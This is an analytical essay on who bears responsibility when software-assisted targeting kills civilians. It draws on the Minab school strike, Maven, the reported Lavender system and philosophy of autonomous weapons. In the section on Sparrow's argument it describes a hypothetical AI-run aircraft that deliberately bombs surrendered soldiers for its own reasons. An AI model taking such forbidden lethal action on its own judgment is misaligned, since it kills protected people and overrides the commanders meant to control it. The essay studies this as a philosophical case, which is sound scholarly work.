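On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. There is no final count, and other figures differ. Iranian state media first reported at least 175 deaths, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and later 168, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts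 cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The local prosecutor's breakdown in Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* totals 156 deaths, including 120 pupils.

The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, walls separated it from the base and the two had separate entrances. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. The school also had a website, and online maps labelled it as a school.

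Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that no single catastrophic decision caused the strike. In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Guard facility. Before the war, staff at Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, loaded the entry into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that grew out of Project Maven. The software then listed the school as a recommended target for the first day.

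After that, specialists, including imagery analysts and lawyers, normally review a target before an operational commander approves it. Nobody from Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams of this kind, and Central Command's had shrunk from ten people to one. The team's review was not required, and the officials could not say whether it would have caught the mistake.

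Most of these people could say they did their part. The analyst wrote down what had changed. A lawyer who read that the building was a Guard facility would have been right that such a facility is a lawful target. The approving commander may have seen an entry that had passed every earlier stage and taken that as evidence it was sound.

Approval at several stages is weaker evidence than it looks if every stage depends on the same record. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 entries on a target list are out of date, and that each of five reviewers has an even chance of noticing an outdated entry. If they check separately, using different evidence, fewer than one of the 20 will get past all five on average. If they all read the same database record, they will tend to miss the same entries, and as many as 10 could get through on average, even with the same number of reviewers and signatures.

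### Who approved the strike?

In March it was unclear who had approved the attack on the school, according to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*, and the later accounts of the investigation do not name anyone either.

It is unclear what the approving officer believed the building was. One person familiar with the strike told reporters that the target list described it as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times referred to a Guard facility. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Some of these accounts could be true together, but each would have called for different checks. An officer who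 thinks a commander is in a building needs recent evidence of where that commander is, while an up-to-date satellite image might have been enough for a factory.

In September 2026 the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It said the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence, because the United States was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. Its report does not bind any court, and the US government rejected the findings.

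Recklessness, the standard from the *Galić* case, would probably not be enough for a conviction at the ICC. The mission's finding is also hard to apply to any one person, because it describes what "the US" knew and a prosecutor has to show what a particular officer knew. The analyst who saw the changes in 2019 presumably had no idea that anyone would attack the site seven years later. The officer who approved the attack may never have heard of the analyst's note. Between them, they knew enough to prevent the strike, but that does not show that either of them was reckless.

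That is no defence for the organisation. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch said in March that the violation "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", because armed forces have to take feasible precautions even when nobody means to hit a school. Connecting two databases and searching for a building on an online map both seem feasible.

### What part did the software play?

Investigators considered early on whether AI had caused the mistake behind the U.S. strike on a school in Iran. In March, officials thought this unlikely and suspected ordinary human error, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The officials said that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets.

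By September the officials describing the investigation gave software a larger role in their account. They said some staff at Central Command had relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They could not explain where this expectation came from. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

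Both accounts may be accurate. The false description of the school was years old, and a program can pass on a false description while working as its makers intended. But if staff believed that Maven was checking the data, and Palantir believed that the staff were, then nobody was checking it. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

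Nobody has published evidence that software chose the school by itself or misread an image of it. The claim that staff relied too much on Maven comes from anonymous officials describing an unpublished report. It's also unproven that the staff would have checked the building more carefully without Maven, since armies bombed wrongly listed buildings long before they had such software.

### A thousand targets in a day

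American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or one every 86 seconds. Planners had drawn up the list beforehand and many people worked on it at once, so that figure doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing a target. But the officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and Maven reduced much of that work to minutes.

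Such software also reduces the number of people involved. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps needed 20 people, while the 2003 cell had needed more than 2,000.

When a smaller staff plans attacks, each person answers for many more targets. That can make responsibility harder to assign, even though investigators have fewer people to question. A lawyer with ten hours to review 20 targets has half an hour for each. With 200 targets, the lawyer has three minutes for each, which is enough to read a summary but probably not to question it. If one of the 200 turns out to be a school, the lawyer did review it, but it would be harsh to blame the lawyer for not discovering in three minutes what the intelligence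 agencies had missed for years.

If Maven saves several hours on drawing up a target list, commanders can give those hours to the people who verify it, or they can ask for a longer list. That choice affects how much checking their subordinates are legally required to do, because the duty to verify extends only to what is feasible. Three minutes may be all that is feasible for the lawyer, but the commander who set the pace could have allowed more time and should not be able to use the shortage as an excuse.

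### Lavender and the limits set from above

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* published an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence used in Gaza. Intelligence officers told Abraham anonymously that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. They said that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the system had marked someone or to look at the raw intelligence.

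One source in the investigation, quoted by Longreads (2024), said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". The source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. At that rate, one officer could approve the bombing of 180 people in an hour.

The army had checked a random sample of Lavender's results before approving its wide use. According to Ynetnews, the sample suggested that Lavender was 90% accurate, so about one in ten people it marked was not a militant. This error rate is a share of the people marked, unlike the 2% in the earlier road example. A 20-second check that the target was a man would have caught very few of these errors, because a wrongly marked man would still pass.

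Two sources also said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed strikes that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior Hamas operative whom Lavender had marked. A copy of the investigation in the AI Incident Database gives these figures. The sources said that before the war, the army had not allowed any civilian deaths in attacks on low-ranking militants. On several occasions, they said, it approved killing more than 100 civilians in an attack on a battalion or brigade commander.

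Those allowances were targeting rules. If the sources are right, someone senior decided in advance how many civilians a strike on a given rank of militant could kill, and the officers who authorised each strike applied that number. Suppose Lavender marked a man as a junior operative and the staff expected a strike on his home to kill 12 of his relatives. The officer with 20 seconds did not have to decide whether 12 deaths were too many, because a superior had already set a higher limit. The officer also did not have to decide whether 90% accuracy was good enough.

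Schmitt wanted any preset limit on civilian harm to be very conservative. An allowance of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior fighter is hard to describe that way, and Lavender's error rate makes it look worse. If strikes fell evenly across the people Lavender marked, about ten in every hundred would be aimed at someone who was not a militant. Killing him would bring no military advantage, yet the same allowance would apply to his family. The officer authorising a strike could not tell whether it was one of those ten, but a commander who knew the sample results and approved both the list and the allowance could predict roughly how often such strikes would happen.

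The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes much of this. It told the Guardian, which also reported on the system, that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of people whom soldiers could attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and that staff assess military advantage and civilian harm for each target individually rather than by category. In November 2023, the IDF had acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to another page in the AI Incident Database.

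The two accounts of how targets were checked conflict less than they seem to. The army mostly describes what its directives require, and the sources describe what officers did. An army can require analysts to verify every target while giving them so many that they have only 20 seconds for each. The accounts do contradict each other on the allowances, because the army either set numbers in advance for each rank or assessed every strike afresh. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, judges that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that outsiders cannot fully test the reported claims without access to the systems.

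Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike was probably wrong, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. They offer this as a correction to the critics, but it does little to excuse the commanders. If hurried officers did not cause the mistakes, the level of error their superiors accepted matters more.

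*+972*'s account points to decisions by a few senior people at least as much as to people handing a decision to a machine, which is what it is often cited for. These senior people approved the lists, accepted the error rate and set the allowances. The public does not know who they were, but that is a different problem from nobody being responsible.

### How readily do people accept a machine's advice?

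Critics of both campaigns suspect automation bias, which researchers have seldom tested on soldiers. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge each aircraft by the shape of its wings and tail, which might be partly hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was sometimes wrong.

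The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. These people were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. In a separate analysis of only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimates were about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public.

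Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, which the researchers interpret as a sign of distrust in algorithms. That figure is probably too high because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include trials in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

The experiment suggests that future officers do not simply obey a machine, and that training may help. But it is only weak evidence about a real campaign, because the cadets judged ten aircraft each in a survey that took about 12 minutes, and nobody was demanding more targets from them. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers said that the adviser had been extensively tested, which is sensible only if the tests resemble the task.

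More importantly, Kahn and colleagues measured only whether people follow bad advice. Automation bias also includes failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, which their design could not detect. Officials described this kind of error at Central Command, where staff reportedly assumed the intelligence was current because Maven gave no warning.

Results from other fields are mixed. Among the studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. The effect was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, and several of the studies that found it used online workers who were paid by the task and had little reason to be careful. However, a review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more of these errors with software that was consistently very accurate than with software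 whose accuracy varied. An officer who has approved 200 good recommendations in a row may look less closely at the next one, and this habit is hard to prevent because it has done no harm so far.

People can also do harm by rejecting a machine's output. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and that the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

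Responsibility also depends on whether an officer trusts the software out of habit or on instruction. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the senior people who made that decision are at fault, not a biased operator. If *+972*'s sources are right about the sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, an officer who accepted a name after 20 seconds was doing roughly what superiors had allowed, and better training against automation bias would not have changed that.

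### Where the blame goes

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside, this person protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation that chose it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so pilots who were used to relying on it had only minutes to work out what was wrong. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' errors.

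The captain in the brigade example is in a similar position. The captain's name is on the launch record, and no one touched the munitions later. Investigators will learn this well before they learn who accepted the developer's default settings or drew the marked area.

Rules that nobody has time to follow can also leave the blame with the people expected to follow them. The Israeli army says its directives require analysts to verify each target independently. If the reported workload made this impossible, an analyst who approved the wrong man broke a directive, while the officer who demanded more targets did not.

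There is little evidence so far that junior people have been blamed in either campaign, and no one has visibly been blamed for Minab. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered an administrative investigation in March, of a type that can lead to disciplinary action, according to Al-Monitor (2026). A general from outside the command led it. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version of his report in April and Central Command has held it since, Egypt Independent reports. In October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon had not released it by early December.

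Elish's idea is therefore a prediction about the report, which has not yet appeared. The report could name a database manager or a target analyst and stop there. It could also say who decided to leave the civilian-harm team out of the planning. Until it appears, it is hard to test President Trump's remark in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened at Minab, although the officials who spoke to the press seemed able to say a good deal about it.

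### Does software leave a clearer trail?

Software could also make responsibility easier to find. When officers plan a strike through conversations and paper maps, investigators depend on memory. A planning system can record who opened a file, who changed a target's description, who approved it and when. If a commander sets an allowance for civilian deaths or a required level of confidence, the system can store the number next to the commander's name. A commander would find it much harder to deny setting that number than creating an atmosphere in which officers took risks.

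Minab gives this argument some support. The analyst's note from 2019 survived, so the Pentagon can establish that someone in American intelligence had noticed the changes, and roughly when. Without the note, officials could have said nobody knew. In Gaza, time stamps could largely settle the dispute over the 20 seconds if Lavender or the systems around it recorded when officers opened and approved each file.

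The same note did not protect the children, because the people choosing targets never saw it. A record of approval also does not show how carefully the officer thought. A file with 12 names on it may show only that 12 people trusted each other. A very short review would be suspicious, but an officer who knew about the time stamps could leave the file open for longer.

Audit records also belong to the armed forces under investigation, so they are only a partial remedy unless someone outside can read them. The US House of Representatives' defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final Minab report within 30 days of completion, but that gives officials a reason not to call it complete.

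Some of the decisions that mattered most at Minab would not appear in Maven's records. The software could show who approved the target, but not who cut Central Command's civilian-harm team to one person or who demanded such an enormous first day of strikes. The press has already attributed those decisions to Hegseth and to the Trump administration, while the officer who approved the strike on the school remains unknown.

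## Can a decision made in advance carry moral responsibility?

A commander who never opened the test report may deserve blame even if a court acquits them, and the families of the people in the truck would have good reason to say so. Some philosophers argue that if the weapon was autonomous enough, nobody would be to blame, however well or badly anyone planned the attack.

### The argument for a gap

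Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from how we ordinarily assign blame when a machine does harm. We blame the operator if the machine was working as its manufacturer specified, because the operator knew from the manual what to expect, and we blame the manufacturer if the machine had a flaw. Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory fit neither rule. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the people who use it and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the company. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings after it was installed.

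In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about war. He imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It acts for reasons, such as the burden of guarding prisoners, and a human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine in turn, and concludes that none of them can fairly be blamed.

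Together, the two papers give this argument:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. When a learning weapon chooses a target, no human has enough control over that choice or can foresee it.
3. The weapon itself cannot deserve blame.
4. Therefore nobody deserves blame for the harm.

Sparrow thinks we owe even our enemies someone who can answer for their deaths, because otherwise we treat them like vermin. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically cause such deaths and concludes that armies should not use them. Matthias thinks societies will not give up learning machines, so they will have to change how they assign responsibility.

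### What the commander should have known

Premise 1 is plausible, but a lot depends on what "could foresee" means. Matthias requires people to know the particular facts surrounding their action. Taken literally, this requirement would excuse the commander who left the report unread, just as Article 30 of the Rome Statute does. But we blame a driver who skips every brake inspection and then can't stop at a crossing, even though they didn't know the brakes were failing.

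Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, discusses the case of Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who, with others from his platoon, raped and murdered a 14-year-old girl and killed her family. The US Army had to waive Green's criminal record to enlist him. Before the murders, he told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill, yet he stayed on duty with a weapon. His superiors did not intend the murders or know that he would commit them. Schieman still blames them, because they had overwhelming evidence that he could not be trusted to judge whom he was permitted to kill. In Schieman's view, a commander's competence matters morally, as do the commander's knowledge and intentions.

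The same reasoning applies to a commander who had a report on the munition's mistakes but did not read it. Premise 1 is therefore acceptable only if it covers what people should have foreseen. Schieman finds this more worrying than a gap in responsibility. As weapons become more complex, commanders have to understand more to use them responsibly, so more people may share the blame when a machine kills wrongly.

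### Controlling a risk without choosing the truck

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control, but denies that commanders lack it. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that the outcome would happen in all relevantly similar situations if the commander gave the order, and in none of them if the commander did not. He treats this as sufficient for control, but leaves open that there may be other ways to have it.

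The brigade commander controlled whether civilians on that road faced a risk from the munitions, because approving the rules created the risk and rejecting them would have avoided it. But the commander did not control whether a munition hit this particular truck. If the driver had set off ten minutes later, the same order might have killed nobody, or a different family. On the busy road, about 98% of launches would hit at least one civilian vehicle, and without a launch the munitions would hit none, so the commander came close to controlling whether any were hit. Himmelreich's definition allows for this, since a person can control whether "either this truck or that one" is hit without controlling which. He limits the claim to commanders who could really have chosen not to launch.

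Matthias argues that knowing 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly does not answer the question of responsibility, because it is no guarantee against mistakes. He is right that an error rate cannot explain why a munition hit a particular truck. But a food company that knowingly ships 1,000 jars, 20 of which contain broken glass, is plainly to blame when customers cut themselves, even though it can't say in advance which customers will.

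It is harder to say whether a commander who controls a risk is to blame for the resulting deaths or only for taking the risk. Suppose two commanders with the same information launch autonomous weapons over equally quiet roads, and only one weapon kills a family. Both commanders took the same risk, yet most people would feel that the one whose weapon killed the family has more to answer for. Philosophers call this problem moral luck. It also arises when two drivers are equally drunk and only one hits a child, so it gives no special reason to think that autonomous weapons leave a gap in responsibility.

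Sparrow concedes that if a weapon's autonomy means only that it sometimes kills people nobody meant to kill, using it is like firing long-range artillery. The officer accepts that some shells may land off target and remains responsible for firing. This reasoning covers the brigade's munitions, which compare sensor readings with a fixed profile. Sparrow denies that it covers a future weapon that really chooses its targets for its own reasons. He compares such a weapon to a child soldier, who makes enough decisions to escape the commander's control but understands too little to deserve punishment.

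The comparison between autonomous weapons and child soldiers counts against the claim that nobody is responsible when a weapon acts unpredictably. A warlord who gives a ten-year-old boy a rifle and sends him into a village cannot predict whom the boy will shoot. Few people would conclude that nobody is to blame for the deaths, because sending someone so hard to control is a large part of what the warlord did wrong.

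Commanders who launch weapons they cannot predict are in a similar position. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that if nobody can reliably understand a system in a given setting, the people who authorise its use there are morally culpable for doing so. Leveringhaus (2022) surveys three ethical objections to autonomous weapons, including the responsibility gap. He finds that some of the objections do not distinguish autonomous weapons from older ones, and that the problem at present is that autonomous weapons are unpredictable.

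This weakens premise 2 considerably. A commander who knows that a weapon is unpredictable already does wrong, and deserves blame, by launching it among civilians. A gap in responsibility can open only when the people involved had good reason to think they could predict what the weapon would do and were mistaken.

### Sharing blame along the chain of command

Few philosophers in this debate dispute premise 3. Sparrow argues that we can blame only something we could punish, and that punishment has to make its target suffer in a way that might move us to sympathy or remorse. A machine that could suffer like that would have moral claims, so replacing soldiers with it would defeat the purpose, because we would have to grieve for it too.

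If people share responsibility for what the machine does, nobody has to be able to blame the machine itself. Sparrow assumes that when an agent acts autonomously, no one else can be responsible for the act. Schulzke replies in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that armies have never worked that way, because a military hierarchy divides responsibility among its levels and restricts what people at each level may decide. In the brigade example, the developer would answer for the target profile, the commander for the area and the hours, and the captain for the timing of the launch. Schieman adds that on Sparrow's strict view no soldier has ever acted autonomously in war, because soldiers always fight for purposes others have chosen.

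The Green case also shows that one person's blame need not reduce another's. His superiors' negligence doesn't make Green less blameworthy, and his guilt doesn't excuse them. So a commander isn't necessarily less to blame because a munition made the final selection.

However, the comparison with soldiers is limited because Green, unlike a munition, could be blamed even if all his superiors had behaved perfectly. If a munition takes the soldier's place and everyone above it decided reasonably, Schulzke's division of responsibility shows who made each decision but not that anyone did wrong.

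### Control exercised beforehand

In November 2025 the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* published a detailed defence of weapons that nobody supervises after launch. Its author, Wood, rejects the idea that people have meaningful control over a weapon only if they oversee or approve each strike. By that standard, even long-range artillery would be morally suspect. He argues that people can exercise control in advance, under these conditions:

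- The people who develop and use the weapon act in good faith and try to comply with the law.
- The weapon does not learn while it is in use.
- The people who deploy it set narrow limits on where and for how long it operates.
- They choose targeting parameters that suit its sensors and compensate for its weaknesses.
- They understand it well enough to "reasonably foresee the outcomes it will bring about", and know how to narrow the range of those outcomes.

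The precautions also have to become more extensive as the time and distance between launch and strike increase.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that relies on radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A competent commander would keep it away from building sites and farms, or use it at night when the drivers of heavy machinery are at home. If the weapon destroys a bulldozer anyway, Wood says, the commander still controlled it, just as a soldier controls a grenade without controlling every fragment. He does not claim that this control makes such attacks permissible. A person who fires a gun blindly into the air also controls the gun, he writes, but is using it criminally.

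The ban on learning in the field matters most for the gap argument because it excludes the machines that worried Matthias, whose behaviour changes after testing. Wood therefore makes the absence of learning weapons a condition of control, rather than refuting the gap argument as it applies to them.

The brigade commander met most of the conditions. The munitions had fixed software, a marked area and a three-hour limit, though people could disagree about whether three hours over a public road is narrow. The last condition is understanding the weapon well enough. A commander who had read the test report and counted the traffic would probably have met it, but one who had not read the report would not.

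This is a problem for Wood. If control requires competence and blame requires control, careless commanders could escape blame by staying ignorant. His remark about the person firing into the air suggests a better answer, which is to trace the blame to an earlier choice. The commander could have read the report before approving the rules and is to blame for approving them without reading it.

Wood also thinks that some decision-support systems threaten human control more than autonomous weapons do. He distinguishes machines that extend a person's will from machines that people "offload" it onto. A planner who spends a morning setting limits for a munition is making real decisions, while an officer who approves a name from Lavender after 20 seconds may be making hardly any, even though only the officer is in the loop. The distinction is useful, but planners can offload decisions too. If the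 staff took the search area and the confidence threshold straight from software, the targeting rules might reflect very little human thought.

### A patient's instructions and a commander's

To make commanders do that thinking, Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems that act too fast for people to follow, or so slowly that people stop paying attention. It resembles the advance care directives that patients have used since the 1970s to tell doctors which treatments, such as tube feeding or resuscitation, they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

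Commanders start preparing well before an operation. They work with the system during its development and later in trials, exercises and simulations. The simulations slow down a near-instant cyber defence and speed up a long undersea patrol so that people can follow them. Experts explain what could happen and how likely it is. Then, without time pressure, the commander decides what the system may do. The commander also has to consider what it will fail to do, such as help a vessel in distress. Devitt expects states to ratify the commander's directives. If something goes wrong, reviewers can compare the system's behaviour with what the commander authorised.

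A signature alone does not make the directive valid. Devitt says that commanders are morally responsible only if they decide freely, know enough about the circumstances and are capable of the task. She takes a further test from medicine, where a directive loses force if the patient had misleading or insufficient information, and carries more weight after repeated conversations with experts than after one. By the same test, if someone gives a commander only part of the facts to get a signature, the commander is not fully responsible. If the developer hid the munition's results on civilian trucks, the developer would bear much of the blame for the strike.

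Devitt acknowledges that advance directives have a poor record in medicine, because illness changes quickly and patients and doctors struggle to discuss every situation that might arise. She answers that a machine, unlike a patient, can be restricted to a few functions and will not change its mind. That makes the munition easier to predict but doesn't make the traffic any more predictable.

She also admits that the analogy is flawed, since commanders do not put their own bodies at risk when they sign. She replies that they risk legal consequences and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something terrible. Those risks may make commanders take the decision more seriously, but the more important difference is consent. A patient's directive has authority because patients may decide what happens to their own bodies. The people in the truck agreed to nothing, and no amount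 of preparation lets a commander consent for them. The commander's directive is therefore closer to a signed order than to a consent form. It is good evidence of what the commander knew and chose, but it does not justify the choice.

The comparison fails in two further ways. Patients write directives because illness may leave them unable to decide. The brigade commander was awake at headquarters throughout, and lost the power to decide partly by approving munitions that keep operating without a radio link. Patients also have doctors and relatives who can interpret their wishes when something unexpected happens. When a family drove into the marked area, nobody was there to consider what the commander would have wanted.

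### Accepting blame and deserving it

Agreeing beforehand to take the blame does not make a commander deserve it. Some philosophers have proposed a "blank check," in which people hold themselves responsible for whatever a military robot does. This would give the victims' families someone to blame, but a father who confesses to his son's crime is still not guilty of it, even if the police close the case. Sparrow similarly objects that blaming commanders may make them suffer unfairly for something they could not control.

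Himmelreich describes a weaker kind of responsibility, in which people are answerable for a harm even if they are not to blame for it. They have to explain their decisions and perhaps apologise. This duty often comes with a job. A hospital director, for example, has to explain a death in the operating theatre even though someone else performed the surgery. A commander has the same kind of duty. Sparrow thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were, so the commander's explanation meets part of his demand. But holding the post doesn't make a commander guilty, and a truthful explanation may show that the commander did nothing wrong.

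Oimann and Salatino (2025), of Belgium's Royal Military Academy, ask whether command responsibility could work as a moral solution, whatever its legal difficulties. They distinguish responsibility for deploying a weapon, which the commander clearly has, from responsibility for what the weapon then does. A human subordinate can be held responsible for the act itself, but when a machine carries it out, they argue, part of that responsibility never passes to the commander and remains unassigned.

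They find some support in an experiment by Kneer and Christen, who gave people in Japan, Germany and the United States Sparrow's example. In Japan, participants held a commander who sent an autonomous weapon just as responsible as one who sent a human pilot. In Germany and the United States, they held the commander who sent the weapon more responsible. But they held that commander less responsible than a human pilot who carried out the attack. Some of the pilot's share of the responsibility seemed to participants to disappear when a weapon replaced the pilot.

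That does not prove that any blame is missing. Oimann and Salatino cite Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, who deny that we should measure blame in a case without a human pilot by what a pilot would have deserved. They have a point. When someone slips off a cliff, we don't look for a person to take the blame that a murderer would have deserved for pushing them. But Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, probably goes too far in saying that some human will almost always be responsible for deploying the weapon and for everything that follows. A commander who deployed a weapon for good reasons can be responsible for that decision without being to blame for a result that nobody could have expected.

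Whether commanders feel responsible is a separate question from whether they are. In experiments by Caspar and colleagues, volunteers took turns ordering someone else to give a third person painful shocks. They had a weaker sense of having caused the shocks when they gave orders than when they acted themselves. Those who received the orders also had a weaker sense of this than when they chose freely, so possibly nobody in a chain of command feels fully responsible. Oimann and Salatino rightly refuse to excuse commanders for this, since people can be responsible without feeling it. But they worry that officers may hand unpleasant tasks to machines because they expect less punishment if something goes wrong. They conclude that armies could apply command responsibility to autonomous weapons, but with caution.

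### The truck that still leaves a gap

Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap as a case in which something like an autonomous weapon does harm, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

In most versions of the brigade example, any blame falls on the commander. The commander who wanted to kill civilians is plainly to blame. The commander who knew that about a third of the attacks would hit civilian vehicles chose to impose that risk and deserves blame unless holding the river crossing justified it. The commander who never read the report deserves blame for going ahead without finding out the risk.

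The remaining case is an error that no reasonable test would have revealed, in which steel pipes in low sun caused the munition to mistake the truck for armour. If a careful human gunner would have made the same mistake in that light, the gunner would not have been to blame either. The deaths would be a terrible accident, but using a machine would not have created a gap in responsibility.

Suppose instead that it is noon and a family is sitting in the open back of the truck. Any gunner would see that they are civilians and could hardly call firing on them an honest mistake. The munition strikes because of a fault that thorough testing on local trucks did not reveal. The developer disclosed every known weakness, the commander read the report and chose a quiet road, and the captain had no reason to delay. The commander still has to explain the decision to the relatives, but this version does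 leave a responsibility gap, at least the first time the fault appears, because nobody deserves the blame that a gunner would have deserved.

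## What remains when nobody has committed a crime?

Armies killed civilians by mistake long before weapons could choose targets, and prosecutions seldom followed. The aftermath of three well-known American attacks in which people made every decision suggests what consequences a distant planner can expect when there is no machine to blame.

### Three attacks that people got wrong

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down over the Strait of Hormuz, killing 290 people, 66 of them children. Writers disagree about whether the ship's Aegis combat system mislabelled the airliner or the crew overrode a correct reading, but people authorised the missiles. The US Navy did not publicly punish anyone. In 1996 the United States settled a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice. It agreed to pay the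 families $61.8 million, more than $200,000 for each victim, but never admitted fault.

In Kunduz in October 2015, an American gunship fired on the Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital for half an hour and killed 42 people. The crew was looking for a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away. According to Stars and Stripes' *16 military personnel punished for deadly hospital airstrike in Afghanistan* (2016), they had taken off 69 minutes early for an emergency call and didn't have all the usual information. Their targeting system then directed them to an open field, and they settled on the hospital, which roughly matched the description they had. The hospital was on the American no-strike list, but the crew could not readily consult the list during the attack, according to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. MSF began alerting American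 officials at about 2:19 a.m., and the firing continued until about 2:38.

CENTCOM (2016), the American headquarters responsible for the region, said that some of those involved had broken the law of war but not committed a war crime, because none of them knew the building was a hospital. Commanders disciplined 16 people. One was suspended from command, seven received reprimands, six counselling and two retraining, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016). Texas Public Radio (2016) reported that the most senior was a two-star general. Stars and Stripes wrote that the general lost command, though CENTCOM did not make clear which officer did. More than 170 people and families received condolence payments of $3,000 to $6,000, and the Pentagon approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital.

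On 29 August 2021 a drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine members of his family. American drones had watched his car for hours, and analysts mistook the bundles men loaded into it for explosives, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Misidentified target causes deaths of innocent Kabul residents in U.S. drone strike*. The large containers held water that Ahmadi had collected at work because his neighbourhood was short of it, according to the Washington Examiner's *US gives no answer on relocations, compensation for drone strike victims’ family*. An Air Force inspector general found no breach of the law of war, and in December 2021 the Pentagon said nobody would face punishment. It had offered condolence payments of an unspecified amount, according to Reuters' *US offers condolence payments to family of Afghans killed in Kabul*. The Intercept (2023) reported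 that the family was still waiting for the money in May 2023.

The three attacks killed 342 people, and nobody stood trial. Kunduz was the only attack that led to public penalties, and most of those were letters, counselling and retraining. A planning commander is usually further from the deaths than the people in these cases were, and can also argue that someone else made the last mistake.

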